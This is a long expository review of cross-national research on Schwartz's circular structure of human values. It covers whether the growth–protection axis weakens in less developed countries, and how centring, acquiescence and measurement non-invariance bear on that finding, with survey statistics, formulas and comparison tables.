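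The index also correlated at .48 with phi on the growth–protection axis, so it accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation between groups. That leaves plenty of room for other causes and for exceptions such as South Korea. But if the misfit were only small, scattered local deviations, it should not correlate with development. Wolfgang Bilsky, Michael Janik and Schwartz had already reported a similar link in the ESS. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain it by saying that more developed societies give people more autonomy to choose goals of growth and self-expression.

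## The case that the structure changes with development

Schwartz and Cieciuch treated the link between development and the growth–protection axis as a qualification to a nearly universal structure. Other researchers think it is the main finding. They think people everywhere differ over whether to put social or personal goals first, but the conflict between growth and protection becomes important only as a society develops. The values of a less developed population would then lie close to a line, and this line would widen into a circle as the country grew richer.

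If this is right, the growth–protection axis should strengthen steadily with development while the social–person axis stays much the same. Small local deviations would not follow this pattern, and a general difficulty in telling values apart would weaken both axes.

### Noise and real differences

Any sample of a few hundred people will depart somewhat from the theoretical circle by chance. In *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (2008), Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues, including Schwartz, tried to separate this noise from real differences between populations. They used SVS data from one student sample and one teacher sample in each of 38 countries.

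The average map across all the samples matched the theory very well, which suggests that poor matches came from differences between samples rather than from a theory that is wrong everywhere. Fontaine and colleagues found that chance accounted for some of these differences but not all of them. Students matched the average structure better than teachers did, and Western samples matched it better than non-Western ones.

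The remaining differences also followed development closely. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, report that in this analysis the standardised regression coefficient between a country's development and its samples' deviations from the average was −.879, after controlling for whether the respondents were students or teachers. This coefficient can be read much like a correlation. Sampling noise could not produce it, because chance errors should not be larger in poorer countries when the samples are of similar size.

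Rudnev and colleagues report that the ten values largely kept their order on the maps, but in less developed countries some growth and protection items sat closer to the centre, which flattened the circle into an ellipse.

Fontaine and colleagues then checked this without a map. They averaged each person's centred ratings of 11 growth items, such as being broad-minded, and of 15 protection items, such as preserving one's public image. Within each sample, they correlated the two averages. The correlations ranged from about −.7 to −.2 and were more negative in more developed countries. The coefficient for their relationship with development was −.765.

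The two results partly overlap. When an ellipse is narrow, a small random error can move an item across it into the wrong region, so a weak growth–protection axis will produce more misplaced items even if nothing else about the structure has changed.

### The pattern in representative samples

Students and teachers may differ more from the general population in some countries than in others. *The structural organization of human values* (Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, 2011) therefore looked for the same pattern in 71 representative samples from 32 countries. The data came from the first three rounds of the ESS (2002 to 2006), which used the PVQ-21 questionnaire.

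Bilsky and Janik (2008) had already mapped these samples in a conference paper, also titled *The structural organization of human values*. An MDS program moves the points on a map until no small move improves the fit, so the result can depend on where the points begin. Bilsky and Janik started every item at its theoretical position. They preferred the map closest to the theory even if another had slightly lower Stress, so their method favored the circle.

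They also removed respondents who had left items blank or given the same answer to more than 16 of the 21 items. These exclusions made some samples less representative. In the 2004 round, 92% of German respondents remained, compared with 71% of Ukrainian and 46% of Irish respondents.

According to their summary tables, 42 of the 71 maps matched the theory exactly. In the other 29, the most common deviation was that universalism lay behind benevolence, as seen from the centre, instead of beside it. This happened in 15 samples from ten countries, seven of them formerly communist and the others Cyprus, Italy and Turkey.

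Bilsky and Janik considered this a minor deviation because universalism and benevolence both belong to self-transcendence. But universalism should lie nearer the growth pole, and the map doesn't show that difference if the two values lie in the same direction from the centre.

Bilsky and colleagues counted the deviations in each country by hand and found that the number of deviations correlated at −.649 with development. They also repeated Fontaine and colleagues' check, with five growth items and seven protection items. This time the correlations between growth and protection ranged from about −.7 to −.4 across countries, and these values correlated at −.852 with development. Development therefore accounted for about 73% of the variation between countries in the growth–protection contrast, but only 42% of the variation in the number of deviations.

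A count of deviations is less sensitive because it records only whether a value has crossed a boundary, and the contrast can weaken a great deal before that happens. On Bilsky and Janik's maps, Ukraine had ten separate values and one minor deviation in both 2004 and 2006. Strack and Dobewall measured the growth–protection axis in the same two rounds, and Ukraine's was among the weakest in Europe.

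### How much of the contrast comes from centring

Growth and protection correlate at −.4 even in the least developed ESS countries, which seems to show that the two still conflict there. Strack and Dobewall object that centring by itself creates negative correlations, because centred ratings sum to zero and high ratings on some items must be offset by lower ratings on others.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose that all $N$ items have the same variance and that every pair of them correlates equally, so there is no value structure at all. After centring on all $N$ items, the correlation between the average of $m$ items and the average of $n$ different items is

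$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{mn}{(N-m)(N-n)}}.$$

For the ESS analysis, $m=5$, $n=7$ and $N=21$, which gives −.40. For the SVS analysis, 11 of the 55 items are growth items and 15 are protection items, which gives −.31.

The weakest contrast in the ESS is therefore about as strong as centring would produce without any conflict between growth and protection, and the weakest in the SVS is weaker than that. These baselines are rough, because real items do not all correlate equally and the social–person axis can push the result either way. They do not affect the finding that the contrast grows with development, since researchers centred the ratings in every country. But given these baselines, a correlation of −.4 is poor evidence that the growth–protection axis exists in a particular country.

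### Measuring the size of each axis

Strack and Dobewall wanted a measure of each axis with a clear absolute size. They added a fourth ESS round, from 2008, which gave them 98 samples from 33 countries.

To locate the axes in the pooled data, they first centred the answers to the 21 items, extracted two factors and rotated them by 45 degrees to match the growth–protection and social–person axes. They then moved every item to the edge of a circle with a radius of 1, keeping its direction from the centre. The table shows the resulting positions of some items.

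| Item | Position on growth–protection | Position on social–person |
|---|---|---|
| Making one's own decisions | .92 towards growth | .39 towards person |
| Getting respect and having others do as one says | .99 towards protection | .13 towards person |
| Treating everyone equally | .61 towards growth | .79 towards social |
| Being humble and modest | .10 towards growth | .99 towards social |
| Seeking adventure and taking risks | .28 towards growth | .96 towards person |

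They used these positions as fixed loadings in a factor model. A person's answer to item $i$ is

$$x_i = A + g_iG + s_iS + e_i,$$

where $G$ and $S$ are the person's scores on the growth–protection and social–person axes, and $g_i$ and $s_i$ are the item's positions from the table, with signs for direction. $A$ is acquiescence, which affects every item equally, and $e_i$ is whatever remains. The model treats $A$, $G$ and $S$ as uncorrelated within each sample.

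With the loadings fixed, the program estimated only how much people in each sample varied on $A$, $G$ and $S$, and how much variance remained in each item. Since the model has a separate term for acquiescence, Strack and Dobewall could fit it to the raw correlations and avoid the negative correlations that centring creates. The average RMSEA was .078, just under the usual limit of .08.

The growth–protection axis accounted for about 11% of the variance on average, ranging from 2% in Turkey in 2008 to 22% in Austria in 2002. The social–person axis accounted for about 19% on average, ranging from 10% in Turkey to 29% in Slovakia, both in 2008. The growth–protection axis is therefore usually the weaker of the two, even in Europe as a whole.

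To measure development, Strack and Dobewall combined five World Bank indicators:

- income per head
- the share of workers in insecure self-employment or unpaid family work (reversed)
- women's share of seats in parliament
- broadband subscriptions
- the number of people working in research and development

Turkey in 2004 scored lowest on the resulting index, and Sweden in 2008 scored highest. The index correlated at .76 with the variance of the growth–protection axis in comparisons of countries within the same survey round, and at .69 across all 98 samples. Its correlation with the variance of the social–person axis was only −.17.

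This difference between the axes is the best evidence that the structure changes. If people in less developed countries simply answered more carelessly, both axes should shrink. But samples from less developed countries also showed more acquiescence, so poor measurement could still explain part of the difference.

### Which countries fall below the line

Strack and Dobewall used 4.76% of the total variance to judge whether the second axis was large enough to count. This follows the Kaiser criterion, a common rule of thumb that keeps a dimension only if it accounts for more variance than a single item. Each of the 21 standardised items contributes one twenty-first of the variance, or 4.76%.

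Nine samples from five countries had less than 5% on the growth–protection axis: Ukraine in all three of its rounds, Turkey in both of its, Hungary in 2002 and 2008, and Romania and Slovakia in 2008. Strack and Dobewall concluded that nearly a tenth of the samples seemed to lack a second dimension, though they described the exercise as a "game of numbers" meant to sharpen the debate.

The measure is too crude to establish whether a country's values have one dimension or two. Hungary was below 5% in 2002, above it in 2004 and 2006, and below it again in 2008, but its values are very unlikely to have gained and lost a dimension in six years. The model also tests only for the second axis found in the pooled European data. If Turkish values had a second dimension made up of different items, most of it would be counted as error. Turkey's 2% therefore shows that the European growth–protection axis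 is almost absent there, but not that Turkish values have only one dimension.

The formula from the earlier invented example shows what such a small axis would do to the correlation between self-transcendence and openness to change. For Turkey in 2008, the social–person variance $a$ is 10 and the growth–protection variance $b$ is 2:

$$r = \frac{b-a}{a+b} = \frac{2-10}{2+10} \approx -.67.$$

Two groups of values that should be neighbours would be strongly opposed. Random error would bring the observed correlation closer to zero, but the figure is within the range that Rudnev and colleagues found in surveys, where the most negative correlation in 376 samples was −.72. The table applies the formula to two other cases.

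| Sample | Social–person variance | Growth–protection variance | Correlation implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 98 samples | 19.4% | 10.9% | −.28 |
| Turkey, 2008 | 10% | 2% | −.67 |
| Slovakia, 2008 | 29% | under 5% | below −.71 |

Turkey and Slovakia have similar correlations, but the patterns behind them differ. In Turkey both axes are weak, as one might expect if the questionnaire worked badly there. In Slovakia the growth–protection axis is weak, but the social–person axis is the strongest in the dataset. Slovak respondents clearly distinguished between values, so generally poor measurement is a less convincing explanation for their results.

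The sixth ESS round, held in 2012, provides similar evidence. Rudnev (2018), in *Relations between values vary with economic development*, reports that openness to change and self-enhancement correlated negatively in France but strongly and positively in Slovakia. The formula predicts a strong positive correlation between the two when people differ mainly on the social–person axis.

The five countries with the weakest fit are less developed than most of Europe, but by global standards they are roughly middle-income or richer. The ESS results therefore cannot show how well the circle fits in much less developed countries. The SVS samples covered more of the world but included only students and teachers.

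Four of the five countries also have a communist past. Strack and Dobewall note that most of the European countries where people gave growth values little importance have both a communist past and a weak civil society. This makes it hard to separate the effects of development from those of communist rule within Europe. Turkey was never communist, which suggests that a communist past is not the only possible cause.

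Romania and Ukraine later passed Schwartz and Cieciuch's test of the growth–protection axis. They may have passed because the questionnaire and samples were different, but Tucker's phi can also fail to detect that an axis is shorter when nothing else about it differs.

### The dispute over "somewhat"

All three teams agree that the contrast between growth and protection is weaker in less developed countries, but they disagree about how serious this is for the theory. Fontaine and colleagues called the variation in the contrast their "most important finding", but also described the theory as an excellent account of the average structure. Bilsky and colleagues wrote that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". Strack and Dobewall argued that "somewhat" is far too mild for such strong correlations with development, and that psychologists should reject the claim that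 the circle is universal.

Strong correlations show how regularly the contrast changes with development, but not by how much. The correlation could be −.85 even if the contrast ranged only from −.70 in the richest country to −.65 in the poorest. Strack and Dobewall's better argument is the drop in variance from 22% to 2%, which is very large.

The two sides also disagree about what the theory requires. Ukraine's maps meet the standard of Schwartz, who thinks only the order of the values matters, but fail that of Strack and Dobewall, who think a circle needs two substantial dimensions.

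But order and size are not fully independent. When an axis has almost no variance, the correlations contain little information about where values belong along it. If the program starts with every item in its theoretical place, some items may stay in the predicted order because the data barely constrain their positions. Ukraine's good maps are therefore weaker evidence for the circle than equally good maps from Austria. "Somewhat less well" fairly describes how many values are out of place in less developed countries, but it understates how weak the growth–protection contrast is in the five countries where it is weakest.

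### Why development might strengthen the axis

Drawing on the psychologist Abraham Maslow, Rudnev and colleagues argue that people turn to growth only after meeting their needs for food, safety and security. Where life is precarious, most people have to concentrate on protection, so they differ little in how much they prioritize growth. In a richer country, some people can pursue growth while others remain concerned with security, and these differences create the second axis.

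To test the idea, they used national income per head as a measure of how easily people can satisfy basic needs. In data from 104 countries, neighbouring higher-order values were more independent where income was higher. This fits the explanation, but richer countries differ in many other ways, and they did not measure whether individuals' needs were met. The explanation also implies that the axis should weaken again if nearly everyone in a very rich country felt secure enough to concentrate on growth, but a correlation that assumes a steady increase cannot test this.

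Strack and Dobewall tested a related idea, that development strengthens the axis by moving the average person towards growth. Within survey rounds, the average importance of growth relative to protection correlated at .81 with the variance of the axis, more strongly than development did. After they controlled for this average, development explained only another 0.6% of the variance, which was not statistically significant (p = .171). They concluded that the shift in averages explained part of the effect of development, although by the usual standard they detected no effect beyond that shift.

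However, Strack and Dobewall calculated both the average and the variance from the same answers. If most people's ratings are near one end of a scale, they have less room to differ, so a shift in the average can reduce the variance without any change in how people's values fit together. Strack and Dobewall acknowledge this problem.

A second proposed cause is a lack of autonomous choice. Strack and Dobewall report that Fontaine and colleagues tentatively linked the weak axis to the share of people who work in agriculture and industry, where personal growth and security may conflict less often and less intensely. Bilsky and colleagues suggested that value structure depends on how often people must make and justify their own choices. Someone who inherits a farm, a religion and a place in the village may seldom have to choose between security and self-direction, while someone choosing a career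 in a large city must do so repeatedly. The three studies of student, teacher and ESS samples did not measure how many such choices people faced, so they did not test this explanation directly.

People with few resources may also understand growth values differently, a suggestion Strack and Dobewall attribute to *Does Social Context Affect Value Structures?* (Fischer, Milfont and Gouveia, 2011). For example, someone whose drinking water is polluted may value nature mainly because it affects their health, which would make caring for nature partly a protection value. This is close to a measurement problem, because the same questionnaire item would measure different values in different places.

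Fischer and colleagues tested the influence of living conditions within one country and one profession by surveying 13,414 physicians from every state in Brazil. Surveying only physicians removed most of the differences in education and occupation that complicate comparisons between countries. The questionnaire had two dimensions similar to Schwartz's, personal against social values and materialistic against humanitarian values, though it was not based on his circle. The overall structure was fairly robust, but the second dimension was less stable than the first, as in the cross-national studies.

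Sampling noise and socioeconomic development both strongly affected how stable the structure was. But Fischer and colleagues found that living conditions explained the effect of socioeconomic indicators on the personal–social dimension, which is supposed to be universal. The study therefore supports the claim that social conditions affect the structure of values, but not that they affect only the growth–protection dimension.

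Strack and Dobewall favour an explanation based on value synthesis, the German sociologist Helmut Klages's 1984 proposal that some people in Western societies had combined values that used to be opposed. In Schwartz's terms, these people care about both justice, which has a social focus, and self-direction, which has a personal one. Before the synthesis, people would differ mainly in whether they favoured social or personal values. Once some people valued both justice and self-direction, the two would form a new region of growth values, and people would begin to differ on a second axis.

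There is some evidence for such a group. Rudnev and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Vladimir Magun, Maksim Rudnev and Peter Schmidt sorted ESS respondents into five groups with similar values. Four of the groups, with about 80% of respondents, lay along the social–person axis. The fifth group, with the remaining 20%, valued both openness to change and self-transcendence highly. It was much more common in richer countries and had no members in some less developed ones.

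A simple calculation suggests that a group of this size could explain only part of the second axis. Suppose a share $p$ of the population combines the two growth values, with $S=0$ and $G=1$. Everyone else has $G=0$ and is split evenly between the two ends of the social–person axis, $S=1$ and $S=-1$. The variance of $S$ is then $1-p$ and the variance of $G$ is $p(1-p)$, so the growth–protection axis has $p$ times the variance of the social–person axis. If $p$ is 20%, the ratio is .20, but in Strack and Dobewall's average sample it was about .56. Under these assumptions, many people outside the group must also differ over growth and protection.

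Value synthesis is also a claim about change over time, and comparing countries at one moment cannot show that people in richer countries once had a simpler structure. A direct test would measure the growth–protection axis in the same country over several decades of development, to see whether the axis grows as more people come to value both justice and self-direction. The theory was already controversial before Strack and Dobewall applied it to the circle, and *Von Realisten und Konformisten* (Roßteutscher, 2004) had argued against it in a leading German sociology journal.

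## The case that the misfit comes from measurement

People everywhere may organise their values in much the same way, but their answers may be a poorer guide to those values in some countries than in others. The debate over development mostly overlooks this possibility and takes people's answers at face value. For example, a woman with little schooling might give up a good deal of freedom for safety if she had to choose. After an hour of other questions, an interviewer reads her 21 portraits of people. Each describes something respectable, such as making one's own decisions or living in secure surroundings, and she says each time that the person is like her. Her answers therefore do not show the conflict she feels between growth and protection.

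This explanation is plausible because the growth–protection axis is weakest where people are most likely to agree with every statement, and because personality questionnaires have similar problems in poorer countries. The main difficulty is explaining why bad measurement would weaken one axis but not the other.

### Agreeing with everything

A person who tends to agree adds roughly the same amount to every answer. Across a sample, this gives every pair of items a shared component and makes their correlation more positive. In the factor model that Strack and Dobewall fitted to the ESS data, the correlation between two standardised items $i$ and $j$ is

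$$r_{ij} = \mathrm{Var}(A) + g_ig_j\,\mathrm{Var}(G) + s_is_j\,\mathrm{Var}(S).$$

For items at opposite ends of the growth–protection axis, the covariance reduces to $\mathrm{Var}(A) - \mathrm{Var}(G)$. These items therefore correlate negatively only if people differ more in how much they favor growth over protection than in how readily they agree with items in general.

In most of Europe they do not. Acquiescence accounted for 12% of the variance in Belgium in 2006, 32% in Turkey in 2008, and about 19% in the average sample. The table shows the correlations these estimates imply for single items at the ends of each axis, before centring.

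| Pair of items | Average sample | Turkey, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Same end of the social–person axis | .38 | .42 |
| Opposite ends of the social–person axis | −.01 | .22 |
| Same end of the growth–protection axis | .30 | .34 |
| Opposite ends of the growth–protection axis | .08 | .30 |

In Turkey, two growth items would correlate at .34, while a growth item and a protection item would correlate at .30. This difference would be easy to miss in the raw correlations.

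Across the 98 samples, the variance due to acquiescence correlated at −.709 with the variance of the growth–protection axis. Its correlation with the variance of the social–person axis was below .10. Only a small part of the negative correlation could be due to arithmetic, where a larger share for acquiescence leaves less for everything else. Leaving acquiescence out of the Turkish total raises the growth–protection share only from 2% to about 3%, and the same arithmetic should have reduced the social–person share too.

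A common cause is more plausible. Strack and Dobewall cite an earlier suggestion that people in less developed countries lack "test wiseness", or familiarity with questionnaires. Respondents who lack it might agree more and distinguish less between portraits. Their answers could then have only one dimension even if their values had two.

The same correlation would appear if the difference in values were real. If people who lack both freedom and safety want both and see no conflict between them, growth and protection items would correlate positively, and the model would count part of that correlation as acquiescence because it has no other term for it. Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, notes that researchers disagree about what the common factor represents. Borg and Bardi cite a longitudinal study that advised against correcting scores for response styles and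 noted that the styles may be meaningful.

Personality researchers include reversed items to separate a habit of agreeing, called acquiescence, from responses to an item's content. A person who claims to be both talkative and quiet shows this habit. *Two Forms of Social Inequality in Students' Socio-Emotional Skills* used reversed items for this reason, and notes that acquiescence is often found among people with lower social status or cognitive ability. The ESS value questions don't allow this check, because all 21 portraits describe someone who finds something important, and a person can rate both wealth and equality highly without contradicting herself.

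The correlations that Strack and Dobewall report allow a rough test of whether acquiescence explains the link between development and the growth–protection axis. Within survey rounds, development correlated at .761 with the variance of the axis and at −.657 with acquiescence, while the variance of the axis correlated at −.694 with acquiescence. Holding acquiescence constant reduces the correlation between development and the variance of the axis from .76 to .56. Acquiescence may therefore account for a good part of the link, but a substantial link remains. The calculation would miss any difficulty with questionnaires that does not show up as agreement.

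Strack and Dobewall also considered respondents who give the same answer to every item, so that all their answers become zero after centring. Most Europeans rate self-transcendence above their own average, so a zero is low by comparison. A simulated respondent of this kind scored −0.98 on self-transcendence and −0.25 on conservation, close to the average respondent in Israel, Latvia and Turkey. A country with many such respondents would appear to favour protection and would also show little variation. This could help explain why the average importance of growth is so closely related to the variance of the axis.

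But rotating these scores by 45 degrees puts the simulated respondent at −0.52 on the growth–protection axis and −0.87 on the social–personal axis. Flat answers should therefore pull a country's average towards the personal end even more than towards protection. Across the samples, acquiescence correlated at −.66 with average position on the growth–protection axis but at only −.04 with average position on the social–personal axis. Real differences between countries could hide some of the expected pull, but flat answering is still unlikely to be the main cause.

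### The opposite distortion

Centring removes the component that agreement adds, but it pushes the correlations between value scores in a negative direction, just as it does those between items. Suppose each person has $k$ centred scores that add up to zero, and each score has the same variance $\sigma^2$ across people. The sum never varies, so its variance is zero:

$$0 = k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,\bar r\,\sigma^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1},$$

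where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between the scores. With ten scores the average must be −.11, and with four it must be −.33. This holds whatever people value. Only the differences between the correlations can carry information about the structure.

Rudnev and colleagues analysed four higher-order scores, which they centred on each person's average across all the items. Centring should make the correlations among four scores average about −.33, though not exactly, because these scores differ in variance and number of items. The six overall correlations they report average −.32, and the table compares each with −.33.

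| Pair of higher-order values | Correlation | Difference from −.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | .09 | +.42 |
| Self-transcendence and conservation | .08 | +.41 |
| Self-transcendence and openness to change | −.41 | −.08 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | −.41 | −.08 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | −.56 | −.23 |
| Openness to change and conservation | −.73 | −.40 |

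Rudnev and colleagues conclude from the negative correlations that self-transcendence and openness to change are consistently incongruent. However, a correlation of −.41 is only slightly below what centring would produce from unrelated ratings. The data show that self-transcendence is much closer to conservation than to openness, but not that people who care about others tend to reject independence.

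Because the average is fixed, the results also depend on one another. When one correlation rises with national income, others have to fall. With schooling controlled, the coefficients for income were .11 for the two growth values, .08 for the two protection values, −.12 for the two social values and −.06 for the two personal values. These almost cancel out, so they are better read as one finding, that the balance between the two axes shifts as income rises, than as four separate confirmations.

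### The same answers without centring

Rudnev and colleagues repeated their analysis without centring. Almost all the correlations, even those between opposed values, became positive, but their rank order stayed similar. The links between national income and the correlations of neighbouring values also reappeared in every model that controlled for schooling.

This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because for some pairs acquiescence predicts the opposite of what they found. Adding acquiescence with variance $c$ to the earlier invented example makes the raw correlation between self-transcendence and openness to change

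$$r = \frac{b-a+c}{a+b+c},$$

which rises as $c$ grows. If people in poorer countries agree more with everything, these two values should correlate more positively there. Rudnev and colleagues found that they correlate less positively. Acquiescence would partly conceal this difference, so it cannot have created it. It could help explain why self-transcendence and conservation correlate more strongly in poorer countries, since for that pair it works in the same direction as the finding.

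Random answers do not explain the pattern either. They pull raw correlations towards zero and centred ones towards about −.33, but in some samples the centred correlations between neighbouring values on the growth and protection sides were as low as −.72.

For measurement to explain the misfit, some items would therefore have to measure different things in richer and poorer countries, in a way that blurs the distinction between growth and protection but not the one between social and personal focus. A tendency to agree with items or answer carelessly is not a specific enough explanation.

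### Three questionnaires with a common format

Rudnev and colleagues think the misfit is very unlikely to come from measurement, because the same bias would have to appear in three instruments and several kinds of sample. This argument is weaker if the instruments are similar.

The three questionnaires have much in common. The ten WVS items were adapted from the ESS portraits, so the wording comes from only two sources. All three ask people to rate their own values, mostly one at a time, and present nearly all of them as desirable. Rudnev and colleagues also centred the answers to all three in the same way. People's wish to make a good impression, or their reluctance to call any decent goal unimportant, could therefore affect the answers to all three questionnaires.

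Poor literacy is harder to use as an explanation here. The people who answered the SVS in this comparison were schoolteachers and university students, and the teachers at least should have been able to follow the questions. The average correlation between self-transcendence and openness was −.36 among the teachers and −.40 among the students, within the range of −.32 to −.45 found in the six ESS rounds.

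Researchers can avoid the common rating format by making people choose between values. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues, in *On the relative importance of personal values*, used computerised paired comparisons because earlier instruments had not measured relative importance directly. Respondents who must choose between two values cannot agree with both. But if they compare every value with every other, the number of choices is fixed, so the scores add up to a constant, as centred ratings do. Paired comparisons can therefore remove acquiescence without removing the negative correlations that centring also produces.

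### Values the ESS cannot tell apart

There is direct evidence that the ESS questionnaire measures some values poorly. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, fitted a ten-value factor model in each of the 20 countries in the first ESS round. In every country, at least two pairs of values were too closely related to separate. After merging such pairs, they found five to eight distinct values per country. Of the 61 merged pairs, 59 were neighbours on the circle.

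For all 20 countries together, they settled on seven values by merging power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. They also had to let four items reflect a second value on another part of the circle. This model reached metric invariance. They rejected a model that also required the relations among the values to be the same across countries, because it fitted worse.

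This result favours a real difference in structure, at least within Europe, because the relations among values differed even though the items seemed to work the same way. But it has limited bearing on the weakest cases, because Hungary was the only one of the five countries where Strack and Dobewall found almost no growth–protection axis that was also among these 20.

The second round also included Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, and the seven-value model then failed. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, had to drop 11 of the 25 countries, including all four of these, before the model fitted. The table shows how many values he could separate in each country.

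| Distinct values | Countries in the 2004–05 round |
|---|---|
| 8 | Belgium, Finland, France, Iceland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland |
| 7 | Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Germany |
| 6 | Great Britain, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Turkey, Ukraine |
| 5 | Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Spain |

The questionnaire therefore works less well in the countries where the axis is weakest. But it also works less well in Britain, Ireland and Spain, and it separated more values in Turkey than in Ireland. Poland, which was much poorer than Britain, was in the top group. A general loss of precision is not related closely enough to development to explain correlations as high as .76.

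Poor measurement can make values merge, but a flattened circle may do so too. In seven of the eight countries where Davidov had to merge further values to compare the first two rounds, he merged self-direction with stimulation. These two values differ mainly on the growth–protection axis. The item about making one's own decisions lies close to the growth pole, and the item about seeking adventure lies much further from it. Where few people differ on growth against protection, self-direction and stimulation will be hard to tell apart even with good questions.

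Rudnev and colleagues did not test invariance in their own data. They relied on an earlier finding of partial metric invariance for self-transcendence and self-enhancement in the first ESS round, and assumed it held for the other two higher-order values and for later rounds. Davidov's results from the second round make that assumption less safe, although he tested seven narrower values rather than the four higher-order ones.

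### What individual items measure

Each ESS portrait has two sentences, which sometimes express different goals. One portrait for power describes a person who wants respect from others and wants people to do what he says. Many people want respect without wanting obedience, so their answer depends on which sentence they notice. This item lies almost exactly at the protection pole, so if respondents in one country think mainly about respect and those in another mainly about obedience, the wording alone will make the axis differ between the two countries.

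*Towards greater validity in Schwartz’s portrait values indicator using experimental research* (2016) reports a test of this format on 52 sociology students in Austria and 61 in South Africa. The students first answered the usual portraits and later rated each sentence separately. The overall statistical test favoured the split version, though the individual tests did not all agree, and a non-statistical comparison favoured neither version. The students were few and well educated, so the experiment provides little evidence about how farmers or pensioners answer the same portraits.

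The two items for one value can also differ from each other. The other power item concerns wealth. Based on the positions Strack and Dobewall give, the two power items lie about 44 degrees apart, more than the 36 degrees each value would occupy if ten values shared the circle equally. Davidov cites work by Desiree Knoppen and Willem Saris, who thought the power items were too different from each other to measure a single value, and thought the same of the universalism items.

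The WVS has one item per basic value, so it measures self-transcendence and self-enhancement with only two items each, and its designers changed two of the ten items between the fifth and sixth waves. If an item appears closer to another part of the circle in some country, researchers cannot tell whether the value itself has a different position there or only the item does. Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge these limits and take only general trends from the WVS. However, it is also their only source of representative samples from outside the ESS countries, so the general-population evidence from the poorest countries comes from the weakest questionnaire.

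Universalism is the clearest case of a value whose survey items work differently in countries at different levels of economic development. Davidov, Dülmer and colleagues reported this pattern in *Using a Multilevel Structural Equation Modeling Approach to Explain Cross-Cultural Measurement Noninvariance* (2012). If poorer people value nature mainly for their health, for example, the item about caring for nature would partly measure protection. Such an error could explain the misfit because it would weaken the growth–protection axis in particular.

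A change in the meaning of the universalism items, including the one about nature, is probably too small to fully explain why the growth axis almost disappeared in Turkey. The nature item lies only .40 towards growth, compared with .61 for treating everyone equally and .76 for listening to people who are different. If each item's contribution to the axis is taken as the square of its position, the nature item supplies about 2% of the total and the three universalism items together about 14%. Several items for other values would also have to change their meaning for the axis to almost disappear.

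Rudnev and colleagues prefer to explain the pattern by real differences in how values relate to each other. When a value has two or three items, researchers can in principle compare the explanations. If only one item changes position, that item's meaning has probably changed, but if all of them move together, the value itself may have moved. This comparison is not conclusive, because translation, shared wording or social pressure can also shift several items at once.

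### Whether a measure needs to be invariant

Some researchers deny that a lack of invariance is so damaging. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) argued that psychologists should judge a measure mainly by how it relates to other variables rather than by how well its items agree. They gave the example of an index of "emancipative values", arguing that its items could fail to converge among individuals even though national averages on the index were strongly linked to other features of societies.

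Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, disagreed with Welzel. He and Hermann Dülmer had tried to test a related index across countries, but the models did not converge because there was too much non-invariance. Rudnev (2016) published Welzel's reply on the same website, in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. Welzel argued that focusing on internal coherence leads scholars to discard measures with important and meaningful external links.

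Even if Welzel is right, his argument does not show that the circle fits. A universalism score might predict attitudes to immigration very well in a country where universalism falls in the wrong part of the circle. The theory is about how values relate to one another, and accurate predictions of other things cannot show that values relate in that way.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, traced much non-invariance to the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, offered a mathematical proof that it arises when groups have different averages on such scales. On a scale from 1 to 6 with an average of $m$, the variance cannot exceed $(m-1)(6-m)$, which is 6.25 when the average is 3.5 but only 2.25 when it is 5.5. So if nearly everyone in a poor country rates security close to 6, correlations with security can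 weaken even if its meaning is the same everywhere.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Bart Meuleman, Tomasz Żółtak and colleagues called several of Welzel's main arguments conceptually and statistically incorrect. They objected in particular to his view that value measures are formative, meaning that the items are added together to define an index and need not share a cause. Schwartz's questionnaires instead assume that a person's underlying value produces similar answers to the items that measure it.

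A ceiling effect is still a reasonable worry for the circle but, as with carelessness, it is hard to see why it would weaken only one axis. Most items measure both axes. The portrait about living in secure surroundings, for instance, lies .65 towards protection and .76 towards social focus. If people in a country had no room to differ on such items, the social–person axis should shrink too. In Slovakia, only the growth–protection axis was weak.

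### What happened to the Big Five

Personality research has more direct evidence on the same question. The Big Five are broad traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) that psychologists have found in many countries, mostly among educated people. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, tested whether the traits also appear in ordinary household surveys. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

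The researchers collected 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries, nearly all conducted face to face. For 14 of these countries, they also had answers from 198,356 people who took a personality test on a website. They corrected all the data for acquiescence and used 15 common items to compare each factor structure with that of a US sample. A congruence of 1 would mean a perfect match, and the traits generally became distinct at about .85.

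| Data | Congruence with the US structure | Datasets with every item under the right trait |
|---|---|---|
| Household and similar surveys | .73 | 2 of 23 |
| Website, 14 of the same countries | .90 | 10 of 14 |

The traits therefore appeared in the same countries when different people answered in a different setting. Laajaj and colleagues conclude that culture is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor survey results. A researcher with only the household surveys might have decided, probably wrongly, that personality has a different structure in poor countries.

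The website users were not typical of their countries. They had chosen to take the test and wanted the feedback, and 81% had been to college, compared with 25% in the main group of surveys. But when Laajaj and colleagues kept only the survey respondents with a college education, congruence stayed at .73. Across regions, congruence rose from about .5 where literacy was lowest to about .7 where it was highest. That relationship was no longer significant when they compared regions within the same country. Low education may make the problem worse, but it does not seem to be the whole cause.

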